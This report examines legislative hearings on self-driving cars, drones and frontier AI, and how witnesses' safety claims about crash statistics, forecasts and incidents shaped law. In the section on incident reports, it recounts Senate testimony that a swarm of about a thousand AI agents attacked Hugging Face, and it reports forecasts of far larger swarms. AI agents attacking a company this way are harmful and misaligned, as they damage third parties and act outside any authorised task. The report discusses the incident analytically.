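# Legislative hearings on self-driving cars, drones and frontier AI: the safety claims made and their effect on law

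## How hearings work and what counts as a safety claim

At a legislative hearing, a committee of lawmakers takes testimony from invited witnesses and questions them. Over the past decade or so, committees of the US Congress and the UK Parliament have questioned companies, academics, campaigners and officials about self-driving cars, drones (aircraft with no pilot on board) and frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time). Much of this testimony is about safety. A manufacturer may tell legislators that its cars crash less often than human drivers do, and a critic on the same panel may reply that the cars have not yet driven enough miles to show it. The quality of the evidence is a separate question from its effect on the law, because legislators can change a bill in response to weak evidence or leave it unchanged despite strong evidence.

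Engineers grade driving automation from level zero to level five. At levels zero to two, the technology supports a human driver, as the House of Commons Transport Committee explained in *Self-driving vehicles* (2023). With this driver assistance, the car may steer or brake, but a person must keep watching the road. From level three upward, an automated driving system is in control. This hardware and software does all the driving within stated conditions, and no one is expected to supervise it, although at level three someone must be ready to take over when asked. Several witnesses told the committee that words such as "autonomous" and "driverless" hide from users this need to be ready to take over.

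### Hearings in the US Congress

Carr (2006), in *Hearings in the House of Representatives*, described hearings as the main formal way committees collect information early in policy making. Committees hold them to examine a bill, check on a government agency or investigate a particular event.

Witnesses testify only by invitation, and the majority party, which holds the chair, largely controls who is invited. *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide by Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, says that committees generally aim for a range of views but may invite only witnesses who hold particular views. Committees also decide the order of speakers and may invite a celebrity to attract press coverage.

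The minority party's one formal protection is the right, in both chambers, to call its own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing if a majority of its members ask the chair before the hearing ends. It rarely uses this right. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025) describes the House rule as a "backstop" because the minority could force an extra day, so the majority usually negotiates and invites a witness the minority wants. When House Democrats on the Financial Services Committee invoked the rule in April 2017, they got a second day of testimony two days after the first. Even when the minority invokes the rule, the chair sets the date and format, and the majority judges which testimony is relevant. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (December 4, 2026) describes the Democrats as the party retaking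 Congress in 2027, so Democratic chairs will draw up the next witness lists on cars and AI.

Witnesses file a written statement in advance and then speak briefly, usually from a shortened version. Committees seldom limit the written statement's length, so witnesses can include their data in full. Most Senate committees rarely put witnesses under oath at hearings on legislation, according to a Congressional Research Service guide to testimony. In the House, witnesses from outside government must disclose federal grants and contracts, and payments from foreign governments, that relate to the hearing's subject and date from the past 36 months, according to the provisions in the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025). They must also state whether they are a director, officer or adviser of an organisation with an interest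 in that subject. The provisions do not mention research money from private companies, which readers of testimony on cars or AI would often most like to know about.

House members each get five minutes to question each witness. Senate committees set their own rules, and several also limit time. Committee staff often draft the questions. A member who doubts a crash rate can ask which miles it covers but has little time to pursue the answer, and the witness can offer to send the figures later. After the hearing, legislators can send witnesses questions for the record, which they answer in writing. Committees may print the answers with the transcript, alongside letters from people who did not testify. These answers and letters contain some of the most useful evidence.

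A committee takes testimony at a hearing, but it amends a bill and votes on whether to send it forward at a separate session called a markup. Under House rules, two members are enough to take testimony, while a markup needs at least a third of the members on most committees, and a majority must be present to send a bill to the full House. The chair must announce a hearing a week ahead but can hold a markup on the third day after notice, with the bill's text public for only 24 hours. Witnesses may therefore have testified about an earlier draft, or about no draft at all. Many bills get a hearing but never reach a markup.

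### Inquiries and bills in the UK Parliament

For each inquiry, a UK select committee issues an open call for written evidence, invites some people to answer questions in person, then agrees and publishes a report. Committees that shadow a government department have up to 11 members, according to the UK Parliament's *Select Committees*, and the government usually has 60 days to reply to their recommendations.

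The House of Commons Transport Committee, made up of Conservative, Labour and Scottish National Party MPs, opened its inquiry into self-driving vehicles in June 2022. It received 53 written submissions and held four oral sessions. The committee's *Oral evidence* (2022) records evidence from a motoring research charity, a transport consultant and the car industry's trade body in October, and from a safety charity, an academic critic and a logistics specialist in November. The committee heard Christian Wolmar, a sceptical author, in March 2023 and the minister in the final session in May. It published its report on September 15, 2023, and the government replied on November 24, according to the UK Parliament's *Self-driving vehicles* page.

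That reply makes the effect of a British hearing easier to trace. The House of Commons Transport Committee had recommended a stricter definition of how safe the vehicles must be, because it found the government's aim, the safety of a "competent and careful" human driver, too weak and too vague. The government rejected the recommendation, and The Independent reported that the Department for Transport called the aim "an appropriate ambition at this time". The government partly accepted another recommendation, on roads and digital infrastructure, and said that work on driver training was under way. The committee published a summary that sets each recommendation beside the government's answer. The aim entered the bill in clause 2, according to the government's response to its own *Self-driving vehicle safety ambition consultation*.

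Congress has no matching step. A US committee may put its conclusions in a bill, but nobody has to reply to the witnesses or list which of their proposals the committee took up. Uptake here means that a witness's proposal appears in a later bill, law, committee report or standard. To measure it, researchers have to compare testimony with legislative text and infer the link.

The British record of government replies to committees is also incomplete. A reply that "work is under way" can mean the government accepts a recommendation or rejects it. The deadline for replying is only a convention. Hansard's *Point of Order* records that when an MP complained in June 2026 that a department had ignored a committee's witnesses, the Chair said it had no power to compel a response. Even when the government agrees with a committee, that doesn't prove the committee caused the change. The Transport Committee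 asked for a new law on self-driving vehicles and the government introduced one within weeks, but the Law Commissions, the public bodies that recommend law reform, had already set out the framework in January 2022, five months before the committee's inquiry opened.

A UK bill's committee stage is closer to a markup than to a hearing. Members debate the bill clause by clause and report amendments. In the Commons, a public bill committee has at least 16 MPs, in proportion to party strength, as TheyWorkForYou's *Courts and Tribunals Bill* page explains, so a government with a majority in the House also has a majority on the committee. House of Commons standing orders allow some of these committees to hear witnesses. Bills that start in the House of Lords generally don't get such hearings, as an MP pointed out in a debate reproduced on John Whittingdale's website.

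The Automated Vehicles Bill started in the Lords. The Commons committee called for written evidence on March 6, 2024, and began line-by-line scrutiny on March 19. The UK Parliament's list of papers on the bill shows seven written submissions, all published on March 19. One came from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, and the others came from two more automation companies, a technology trade body, a law firm, a group of parliamentarians and the charity Cycling UK. MPs could also draw on the earlier inquiry, since the record of the Commons debate of March 5, 2024 lists the Transport Committee's report and the government's reply as relevant documents. The bill became law on May 20, 2024.

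### Four kinds of safety claim

A safety claim is a statement, offered as a reason for or against a rule, that a system is safe enough, safer than an alternative, or dangerous. Much testimony falls outside this definition. For example, the UK government gave the Transport Committee an economic reason to legislate when it said that self-driving vehicles could be worth £42 billion to the country by 2035. Safety claims come in four kinds, and each needs a different check.

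A **measured rate** divides a count of events by something else, such as crashes by miles driven or crashes of one type by all crashes. The UK government told the committee that human error is a factor in over 80 per cent of collisions that cause injury. In the United States, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces February 4th Hearing on Autonomous Vehicles* attributes about 94 percent of all crashes to human error. The figures cover different countries and sets of crashes, but both describe cars with human drivers. A machine that never gets tired removes some causes of crashes and may add new ones, and neither percentage shows how many. The Transport Committee similarly objected to optimistic predictions that rest on human error and ignore other risks.

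A **comparison with humans** needs a rate for the machine and a rate for people, known as the human benchmark. The UK government quoted research by the Institution of Engineering and Technology according to which a self-driving vehicle will make one error for every 10,000 that human drivers make. This ratio compares errors rather than crashes, and most errors on the road don't lead to a crash. The comparison also depends on which humans set the benchmark. A driver who is never drunk or distracted crashes less than the average driver, so a car could beat the average and still fall short of the "competent and careful" standard.

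A **forecast** is a witness's view of what a system will do or when it will arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who leads a research nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, told a Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026 that there was about a 50 percent chance that AI companies would automate all AI research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). Legislators cannot check such a forecast when they hear it, but they can look at how earlier ones turned out. In April 2021 the UK government expected that cars able to keep their own lane without supervision might be on British roads by the end of the year. The industry's trade body later predicted late 2022 or early 2023. The Transport Committee recorded that both dates had passed without the cars.

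An **incident report** describes something that has already happened. Kokotajlo also testified that a self-styled "Swarm" of about a thousand AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. An incident shows that such an attack is possible, but not how often similar agents attack, because nobody has counted the times they ran without attacking anyone. Kokotajlo went on to argue that companies that automate their research will have swarms hundreds of times larger. This is a forecast, which a senator could doubt while accepting every detail of the attack.

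Legislators hear all four kinds of claim within a framing, which is a choice of which problem, cause and remedy to treat as central. The chair often makes that choice before any witness speaks. In the announcement of the February 2026 hearing, the problem was slow adoption of self-driving cars during a race with China, the cause was a patchwork of state laws, and the remedy was a national standard. Jack Stilgoe, a professor of technology policy at University College London, questioned the framing when he asked the UK committee, "if self-driving vehicles are the answer, what is the question?" The framing determines what a statistic can settle. An excellent crash record may show that a car is safe, but it cannot by itself show that Congress should preempt state laws, meaning override them with federal law on the same matter.

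### What each technology gives witnesses to work with

Witnesses have more to count for self-driving cars than for drones or frontier AI. Crashes leave damage, police reports and insurance claims, and companies can log the miles their vehicles drive. Dividing the number of crashes by those miles, called the exposure, gives a crash rate. Disputes therefore tend to be about which crashes to include and which human drivers to compare the cars with.

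The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, writes vehicle safety standards, investigates defects and can order recalls. In 2021 it ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. It does not approve new models before sale. Instead, manufacturers declare that their own products meet the rules, a system called self-certification. In Britain, the Department for Transport makes road safety policy and also promotes the self-driving industry. Through a unit it shares with the business department, it has supported more than £400 million of joint public and private investment in the technology. It therefore had a stake in the vehicles' success when it answered the Transport Committee on safety.

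Evidence on drones is more limited. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airspace, including drones, collects reports from pilots who believe they have seen one near their aircraft. A sighting lasts a moment, and the object may be a bird or a balloon. Nobody counts every hobby flight, so the total amount of drone flying is largely guesswork. If sightings double in a year, operators may have become more reckless, drones may have become more numerous, or pilots may have started looking for them.

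Frontier AI has no agreed unit of exposure. One could count incidents per user, per conversation, per hour of work by AI agents or per model released, and each would give a different rate. A count of past events would also do little to settle an argument about a disaster that has never occurred. Witnesses on AI therefore rely on incidents and forecasts, and legislators have less to check them against. Congress has not set up a regulator to gather the data. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that, as of December 4, 2026, three proposals would create one in the Commerce Department, though one was still a discussion draft.

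### The main hearings, to December 4, 2026

Kokotajlo spoke at the September 2026 session in the table. The session also included legal scholars and cybersecurity experts, as LaCasse reported in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

| Date | Committee | Subject | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 7, 2015 | House subcommittee on aviation | Drones | Michael Whitaker (FAA) and others |
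| October 26, 2022 | House of Commons Transport Committee | Cars | Steve Gooding (RAC Foundation), Nick Reed (Reed Mobility), David Wong (Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders) |
| November 16, 2022 | House of Commons Transport Committee | Cars | Becky Guy (Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents), Jack Stilgoe (University College London), Ian Wainwright (Chartered Institute of Logistics and Transport), among others |
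| March 8, 2023 | House of Commons Transport Committee | Cars | Ed Houghton (DG Cities), Simon Morgan (Institute of Highway Engineers), Christian Wolmar (author), among others |
| May 16, 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law | AI | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Christina Montgomery (IBM), Gary Marcus (New York University) |
| May 17, 2023 | House of Commons Transport Committee | Cars | Jesse Norman (minister), Claire Wren (Department for Transport) |
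| February 4, 2026 | Senate Commerce Committee | Cars | Announced: Lars Moravy (Tesla), Mauricio Peña (Waymo), Jeff Farrah (Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association), Bryant Walker Smith (University of South Carolina) |
| September 30, 2026 | Senate Homeland Security subcommittee on disaster management | AI agents | Daniel Kokotajlo (AI Futures Project) and others |
| Week of November 30, 2026 | Several sessions in Congress, reported by Hashim and colleagues | AI | Jensen Huang (chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia) |

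## The industry case for automated vehicles

Three of the four witnesses at the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing of February 4, 2026 spoke for the industry: Waymo's chief safety officer, Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering and the head of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, a trade body whose members include Waymo, Ford, General Motors and Uber, but not Tesla. Together, they argued that human error contributes to most of the roughly 40,000 deaths on American roads each year, and that an automated driving system cannot drink, text or fall asleep. They said crash records now confirm that the technology makes roads safer. They concluded that delay leads to more deaths and that, because differing state rules cause delay, Congress should pass a national framework.

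### Road deaths and human error

Nobody on the panel disputed the scale of road deaths. Jeff Farrah, speaking for the trade association, said that 40,901 people died in 2023 and over 39,000 in 2024, and that 2022 was the deadliest year for pedestrians since 1981 (*Testimony of Jeff Farrah*, 2026). Lars Moravy of Tesla added that deaths and injuries rose in 2020 and 2021 after 30 years of decline (*Testimony of Lars Moravy*, 2026).

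The law professor on the panel drew a different conclusion from the same number of road deaths. In *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith*, Smith (2026) wrote that driving in the United States is twice as dangerous per mile as in Canada or Australia, and that robotaxis were not yet available to him in Toronto or Sydney. Other wealthy countries cut their road deaths without automated cars, so the number of deaths alone does not show that automation is the remedy.

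The industry witnesses put most of the blame on drivers. Moravy called human error "the leading cause of traffic fatalities". Peña (2026) was more careful in *Written Testimony* for Waymo, saying that errors such as impairment, distraction and speeding contribute to the vast majority of preventable deaths. Farrah cited NHTSA's finding that over 55 percent of people injured or killed on the roads tested positive for alcohol or another drug. A positive test doesn't show that the drug caused the crash, and the title of the study he cited refers to "road users", a wider group than drivers.

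None of the three written statements includes the 94 percent figure, although the committee had cited it when announcing the hearing. Ten years earlier, Google had cited it near the beginning of its testimony.

### The 94 percent claim

The 94 percent figure comes from a two-page statistical summary, NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015). Between July 2005 and December 2007, researchers investigated 5,470 crashes involving cars and other light vehicles, a sample weighted to represent about 2.2 million crashes nationwide. For each crash they normally recorded one "critical reason", meaning the immediate reason for the event that led to the first impact. It was often the last in a chain of failures. They assigned it to the driver in 94 percent of crashes, to the vehicle in 2 percent and to the road or weather in 2 percent. In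 the remaining 2 percent the reason was unknown.

If a driver takes a badly signed bend too fast and leaves the road, the crash would probably count among the 94 percent attributed to drivers, because the survey lists "too fast for the curve" as a driver error. The researchers could record the poor signing as an associated factor, but that would not change the drivers' share. NHTSA warned that the critical reason "is not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash" or as a finding of fault. The researchers also inspected vehicles only from the outside, so they could easily miss internal faults.

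The types of driver error matter more to the case for automation than the total does. About 41 percent were failures to notice something, including distraction and inattention. Another 33 percent were bad decisions, such as misjudging a gap or wrongly assuming what someone else would do. Sleep and similar lapses made up 7 percent. A computer doesn't fall asleep, but it still has to judge gaps and predict other people's behaviour, and it can get both wrong.

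Industry and government speakers soon left out the caveat. On March 15, 2016, Chris Urmson told the Senate Commerce Committee on Google's behalf that "94% of accidents in the U.S. are due to human error" (*Testimony of Dr. Chris Urmson*, 2016). A news report of the hearing, *Industry calls for fast lane for self-driving cars* (2016), quoted him as saying that the accidents "involve" human error, which is a weaker claim. Legislators repeated the stronger claim. The opening statement at a U.S. Senate hearing in late 2016 attributed 94 percent of crashes to "driver error", and in February 2017 the chairman of a House subcommittee, Robert Latta, said that human error accounted for over 90 percent of accidents (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Self-Driving Cars*, 2018). Elaine Chao, then Transportation Secretary, used the figure on television in January 2018 (Streetsblog, *The 94% Error*,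 2020). NHTSA eventually stated on its automated vehicles web page that 94 percent of "serious crashes" were due to human error, though the 2015 summary gives no separate figure for serious crashes.

The best-known objection came from Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. In January 2022 she called NHTSA's use of the figure "dangerous" and said it relieved everybody else of responsibility for safety, according to an Associated Press report in TTNews, *NTSB's Homendy Calls DOT's Serious Crash Stat Misleading*. Her point was that road designers, vehicle engineers and regulators all affect whether a driver's mistake ends in a crash, and a statistic that counts only the last mistake leaves them out. In a Streetsblog interview, *'It Ain't 94 Percent'* (2022), she accepted that drivers bear some responsibility,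 but complained that automated vehicle companies had used the number to argue that "Our car will just fix it."

NHTSA promised to revise the wording, and Streetsblog reported that the agency removed the statistic within days. Homendy has kept to her view. Speaking about aviation eight days before the 2026 hearing, she said that human error in complex systems "isn't a cause; it's a consequence" (Homendy, 2026).

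Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in automated vehicle safety, objected to the conclusion that companies drew from the claim that human error causes 94 percent of crashes. He put the claim first in a "Dirty Dozen" of industry myths, which Critical Link summarised. Fraunhofer's *Autonomous Driving* sets out the tempting inference that removing human error would leave only 6 percent of crashes and make automated cars almost 20 times safer.

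Suppose an automated car avoids a share *h* of human drivers' crashes but causes new crashes at *n* times the human rate. Its crash rate is then (1 − *h* + *n*) times the human rate. The industry's inference assumes that *h* is 0.94 and *n* is zero, which gives 0.06, a 94% reduction in crashes. If *h* were 0.7 and *n* were 0.3, the result would be 0.6, a 40% reduction. The survey contains no information about *n*, and its 94% figure equals *h* only if software never makes the mistakes that human drivers make. Jan Schakowsky, the senior Democrat on Latta's subcommittee, made the same point in 2017 when she asked for enough testing to ensure "that human error is not replaced with vehicle error".

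### From promises to crash rates

In 2016 and 2017 the companies had no good estimate of either quantity. Urmson reported 1.4 million miles in autonomous mode over seven years of testing, with 17 minor crashes, most of which he blamed on inattentive people in other cars. Every vehicle had a test driver who could take over. He gave no crash rate for human drivers for comparison.

Established carmakers appealed to their reputations. Karrberg (2017), in *Statement of Volvo Car Corporation*, opened by recalling that Volvo had invented the safety belt and given away the patent. EV Design & Manufacturing's *lawmakers consider autonomous vehicle regulations* reports that Volvo testified that day alongside General Motors, Toyota and Lyft, and that all four urged a relaxed regulatory environment. It also quotes the Republican congressman Greg Walden as saying that the technology "doesn't have to be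 perfect to significantly improve safety". Mitch Bainwol, the head of a carmakers' alliance, told a Senate hearing that June that the future had arrived but would "take a while to be fully realized", according to The Register's *You're all too skeptical of super-duper self-driving cars, apparently* (2017).

By February 2026 Waymo had driven nearly 200 million miles with nobody behind the wheel and was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas. Peña compared its cars with human drivers covering the same distance in the same cities, on the same types of road. He reported about a tenth as many crashes causing serious injury or worse, a twelfth as many injuring a pedestrian, and a fifth as many in each of two broader categories, crashes that set off an airbag and crashes causing any injury. Peña said in his spoken testimony that the first two figures came from the first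 127 million miles, according to the transcript *Tesla and Waymo execs testify before Senate panel* (2026). His written statement gives the total of nearly 200 million miles without making clear that those two figures cover only part of it.

He also cited a study of insurance claims over Waymo's first 25 million driverless miles, done with Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers. Waymo estimated from the study that there were 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims. Claims are a useful check because they don't depend on Waymo's own crash reports, although Waymo took part in the analysis.

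These figures gave the industry a different argument. A total crash rate counts every crash, whatever its cause, including any new kinds that the software introduces. If Waymo's comparison is fair, which depends on the choice of crashes and human drivers, the industry no longer needs the 94 percent claim. Witnesses still kept the older argument. Urmson said his car "doesn't get tired, distracted, or angry", and Farrah said automated vehicles "do not drive distracted, angry, impaired, or tired".

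The evidence also covers only part of the industry. All the crash and claims comparisons in Farrah's statement come from Waymo's cars. In one, they had 0.87 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, compared with 8.04 for human drivers, a reduction of 89 percent. Moravy gave no crash rate for Tesla's driverless service. He said that Teslas using Full Self-Driving (Supervised) travel an average of 5.1 million miles before a major collision, compared with a US average of 699,000. This is driver assistance, so the figure measures the car and its driver together. Farrah told the same senators that driver assistance "is important and helpful, but it is not autonomous driving". The insurer Lemonade decided to cut its per-mile price by about half when the system is on. Moravy called this "independent validation", but it also concerns supervised driving.

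Waymo also offered evidence about how it decides that a car is ready. Peña described 12 assessment methods, including simulation and track testing, whose results go to a steering committee and then to a safety board. The German testing company TÜV SÜD had audited how Waymo builds its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Three Waymo executives, including Peña, make the final decision on deployment.

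The chairman, Ted Cruz, asked about a Waymo car that had struck a girl in Santa Monica. The girl walked away from the collision. Peña replied that the car had braked hard and that an always-attentive human, as modeled by Waymo, would have reacted more slowly. That comparison depends on the company's own model, which nobody at the hearing could test.

### The cost of delay

If automated cars are ten times safer, each year without them means preventable deaths. Cruz opened the hearing by saying that congressional inaction "is no longer neutral. It is unsafe." Farrah cited a modeling study by the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group. The study estimated that replacing 1.3 percent of California's drivers with automated vehicles could have prevented 411 deaths between 2020 and 2022, and replacing 13 percent could have prevented 1,342. Replacing ten times as many drivers prevents only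 about three times as many deaths, so the estimate appears to depend heavily on which drivers are replaced first.

The argument depends on two further assumptions. One is that Waymo's record predicts how other companies' cars, which use different sensors and software, will perform. The other is that the lack of a federal law is holding back safe cars. Waymo had reached six metropolitan areas without such a law, and by Farrah's count 26 states already had laws allowing deployment. Delay is easier to show in New York, Massachusetts and Vermont, where Cruz said a driver must still be present, and for vehicles built without a steering wheel, which existing federal standards obstruct.

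Koopman told House members in July 2023 that the promised benefits would come only if the vehicles could be made safe and reliable at scale, which he thought might take 5 years or perhaps 25 (*Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, 2023). Waymo's later mileage is relevant to that forecast, but mostly for one company. Smith rejected the premise that caution causes deaths. He wrote that people are dying because the country is "careless about road safety generally".

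### Competition with China

In 2016 Urmson mentioned "national competitiveness" and US leadership but did not name China. Ten years later the statements from Waymo and the trade association each had a section on China. Peña described the United States as "locked in a global race" with Chinese companies, which have heavy state support and the world's largest fleets after Waymo's. He warned that without a national framework, those companies would set safety and technical standards for the rest of the world. Moravy presented China's manufacturing as the threat. Farrah offered senators "choice A", with American leadership, new jobs and safer roads, and "choice B", with Chinese leadership and continued deaths from human error. He did not mention other options, such as a stricter or slower American law.

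The argument about competition with China leads legislators to compare American companies with Chinese ones, rather than automated cars with human drivers or lenient rules with strict ones. A senator who asks for more testing then appears to be helping the Chinese companies. Crash data can't settle which country is ahead, because a company with dangerous cars can still lead one with safe cars. The witnesses connected competition to safety by predicting that the leading country would write the safety rules, but they didn't explain how sales abroad would give it that power.

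By the industry's own figures, the United States is in a strong position. According to Farrah, the Chinese company Pony.ai provides over 26,000 trips a week in China, about a fifteenth of Waymo's total, and Baidu runs about 1,700 vehicles. He called the United States "presently the global AV leader" and acknowledged that it had become so without a federal framework. He was concerned that Chinese firms were expanding into the Gulf, Singapore and Europe with government help. Peña supported a Commerce Department rule that bans Chinese automated driving software from the United States.

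Smith argued that overriding state law would not necessarily make American companies more competitive. He wrote that the industry grew out of federally funded research and then benefited from a choice between California's certainty and Texas's flexibility. Other senators used the China argument against Waymo. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, asked how the company could speak of a race while planning to use vehicles from a subsidiary of Geely, a Chinese carmaker. Peña answered that the vehicles arrive with no connectivity and that Waymo installs its own system in Arizona. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, accepted the race with China as a reason to legislate, so that argument had support in both parties.

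### What the companies asked Congress for

The industry's complaint about state rules has changed little, though its specific requests have changed more. In 2016 Urmson counted 53 bills in 23 states over two years, and five state laws with no common definitions. At a 2026 hearing, Moravy told Cruz that a "patchwork" left manufacturers uncertain about what to build. The day before, United for Autonomy (2026), a coalition that includes carmakers, trucking firms, business lobbies and disability groups, wrote to the committee asking for a federal framework.

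| Who asked | Requests to Congress |
|---|---|
| Google, 2016 | Let the Transportation Secretary approve new technology that is at least as safe as existing standards require |
| General Motors, Volvo, Toyota and Lyft, 2017 | Keep regulation light |
| Waymo, 2026 | Require safety cases; create a national store of crash and mileage data; end the requirement for manual controls in vehicles designed to drive themselves; improve access for disabled people |
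| Tesla, 2026 | Create national standards for automated driving; update vehicle rules written before electric drivetrains, automated driving and remote software updates |
| Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, 2026 | All of Waymo's requests, plus required driving competencies, a federal demonstration programme, paid service during testing, cybersecurity and privacy plans, and driverless trucks across state lines |

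Google had wanted a government official to approve its technology, but the association's 2026 proposal would keep self-certification. Each manufacturer would write its own safety case, as is done in aviation and the oil industry, and hand it over "upon request". Farrah also wanted the data store to exclude crashes below a minimum level of damage and to protect confidential business information. Both limits could make it harder for outsiders to check the crash rates that the industry now relies on for its argument. Moravy's written statement includes no request for safety cases or a data store.

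Farrah said that a federal framework should complement the 26 state laws, "not replace them", with the federal government regulating vehicle design and performance. But two of his requests would directly limit the states. One would expressly allow trucks in interstate commerce to run with no human driver on board, and the other would stop states from using licensing rules to bar people without a driver's licence from riding in automated cars. Smith told the committee that he could not tell what any draft of preemption language he had read would override. He expected years of litigation over that, and pointed out that it is the states that can order an unsafe vehicle off the road.

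## The case for stronger proof before automated vehicles spread

The witnesses who asked Congress for more proof mostly supported the technology. Mary "Missy" Cummings, then a robotics professor at Duke University who had managed a $100 million Navy programme for a robotic helicopter, told senators that she was "wholeheartedly in support" of developing self-driving cars (Cummings, 2016, *Hands Off*). The law professor on the 2026 panel saw "tremendous potential" in the cars (Smith, 2026, *Opening Statement of Professor Bryant Walker Smith*). Both disagreed with the industry about who should judge whether a car is ready, and on what evidence. Cautious witnesses also argued that automation introduces its own failures, that regulators lack the staff and data to catch them, and that Congress was neglecting safety measures that already work.

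### Failures peculiar to automation

Cummings was the only academic to testify at the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing on March 15, 2016. The other witnesses came from Google, General Motors, Lyft and the parts supplier Delphi. She said that the cars were "absolutely not ready for widespread deployment" and certainly not ready to operate without a human in the driver's seat. She said they struggled in standing water, drizzle, sudden downpours and snow, and could not follow a traffic officer's gestures. She warned that a hacker could send a car off course with false GPS signals, and that a $60 laser device could make it detect objects that weren't there. She also expected pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers to deliberately interfere with the cars, either to get ahead of them or for fun.

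Cummings attached a 2014 article, written with Jason Ryan, on why people supervise such systems badly. They called automation "brittle" because it can account only for what its programmers considered. People who have to watch it get bored, and may not know what the machine is doing when they need to step in. In 2009 both pilots of Northwest Flight 188 became distracted while the autopilot was on and overshot Minneapolis by about an hour. Cummings and Ryan granted that automation had also been key to cutting accidents on commercial jets, from about 4 per million departures to 1.4.

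Supervision is a particular worry at level three, because a person may have only seconds to take over. Volvo told a U.S. House subcommittee in 2017 that it would skip that level. Nidhi Kalra of RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, agreed that level three might increase crashes but thought the evidence was too weak to justify a ban, according to the hearing record.

Waymo's driverless mileage has since made some of Cummings's list out of date, but new failures have appeared. In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic signals in part of San Francisco. Smith (2026) told senators in *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record* that Waymo's cars sent requests for help from so many junctions that remote staff could not keep up, and that the cars added to the gridlock. An advisory committee to the Transportation Department, of which Smith was vice-chair, had warned of this problem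 a year earlier. Smith gave Waymo credit for explaining publicly that it had planned for single signals failing and was now planning for wider failures. He added that the power cut affected one part of a city with only a couple of thousand automated vehicles, and that an earthquake or a regional phone outage would be far worse.

Cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake on the same evening, whereas human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately. An average crash rate over millions of ordinary miles is a poor predictor of such shared failures.

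### Evidence chosen by the companies

In 2016 Cummings complained that in robotics "demonstrations are substituted for rigorous testing". Her example was Google's claim of 2 million miles without an accident, a distance that New York's taxis cover in a day and a half. She appears to have had the record wrong, since Google's witness reported fewer miles and some minor crashes at the same hearing, but either distance is small compared with what the city's taxis drive.

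She wanted NHTSA to lead a testing programme built around "corner cases", the extreme conditions a car might face. Testing in easy conditions in California or southern Texas would not be enough. Testers would also try the cars where tall buildings confuse the sensors, where maps are out of date, and where someone is trying to hack the system. Companies would have to disclose how they test and publish the data for experts to check. She based her proposal on aviation, where, she said, the FAA does not let airliners land automatically until it has approved verifiable test evidence.

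A regulator can also publish a figure that nobody can check. Kalra (2017), in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, told the House subcommittee on February 14, 2017 that NHTSA, in its review of a fatal Tesla crash, had found that Teslas with Autopilot, a driver assistance system, had 40 percent fewer crashes that set off an airbag than earlier Teslas without it. The agency did not report how many miles each group had driven or whether the difference could be due to chance, so the figure could not show that Autopilot made the cars safer. Kalra also said that human errors cause more than 90 percent of crashes, but in the summary she cited, NHTSA warns against reading its figure as a cause.

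By 2026 the debate had moved to safety cases, which Waymo and the industry's trade association wanted Congress to require. Under a draft of the SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill on automated vehicles, each manufacturer would keep its own safety case. Michael Brooks (2026), executive director of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, testified to a House subcommittee on January 13 and compared the document to a quiz that manufacturers "write themselves, grade themselves, and never have to turn in". "Never" is an overstatement, since by Brooks's own account NHTSA could demand the document during a crash investigation and the Transportation Secretary could formally request it. But no official would have to read it before the cars went on the road.

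Consumer Reports (2026), a nonprofit that tests cars and other products, made a similar objection in a letter to the Senate Commerce Committee on February 4. It said companies should not "grade their own homework" and asked for independent checks of safety claims and enforceable standards, even if Congress builds the law mainly on safety cases. It also wanted a national database that covers near misses, hard braking, evasive steering and disengagements (moments when the automated system hands over control or a person takes it). Under its proposal, companies could withhold true trade secrets but could not use confidentiality to hide embarrassing incidents. The trade association had asked for a much narrower database.

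Gill Pratt of the Toyota Research Institute told the 2017 House hearing that badly designed data sharing could tempt companies to avoid difficult test conditions, which would make the cars less safe. Kalra warned that disengagements are hard to compare because one test driver may take over sooner than another. These objections are stronger against ranking companies by a single number than against giving regulators the details of what happened.

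Consumer Reports also cited its December 2024 survey of 2,130 American adults. Two in three wanted stricter safety standards for automated vehicles than for ordinary ones, and 3 percent wanted looser ones. The survey is evidence of what the public will accept, but not of how dangerous the cars are.

### The incidents senators raised in February 2026

Members of both parties at the February 4 hearing supported the industry but wanted reassurance, according to the Eno Center for Transportation. The Waymo collision with a girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica had happened less than two weeks earlier, on January 23. Waymo said it told NHTSA the same day, Asian Journal reported, and a federal investigation followed. Peña said Waymo had already changed its software in response to recent incidents (Madden, 2026, *Tesla, Waymo defend autonomous vehicle safety as Congress weighs federal standards*).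 His comparison with a modeled human driver concerned reaction time, but a careful driver who expects children near a school may already have slowed down.

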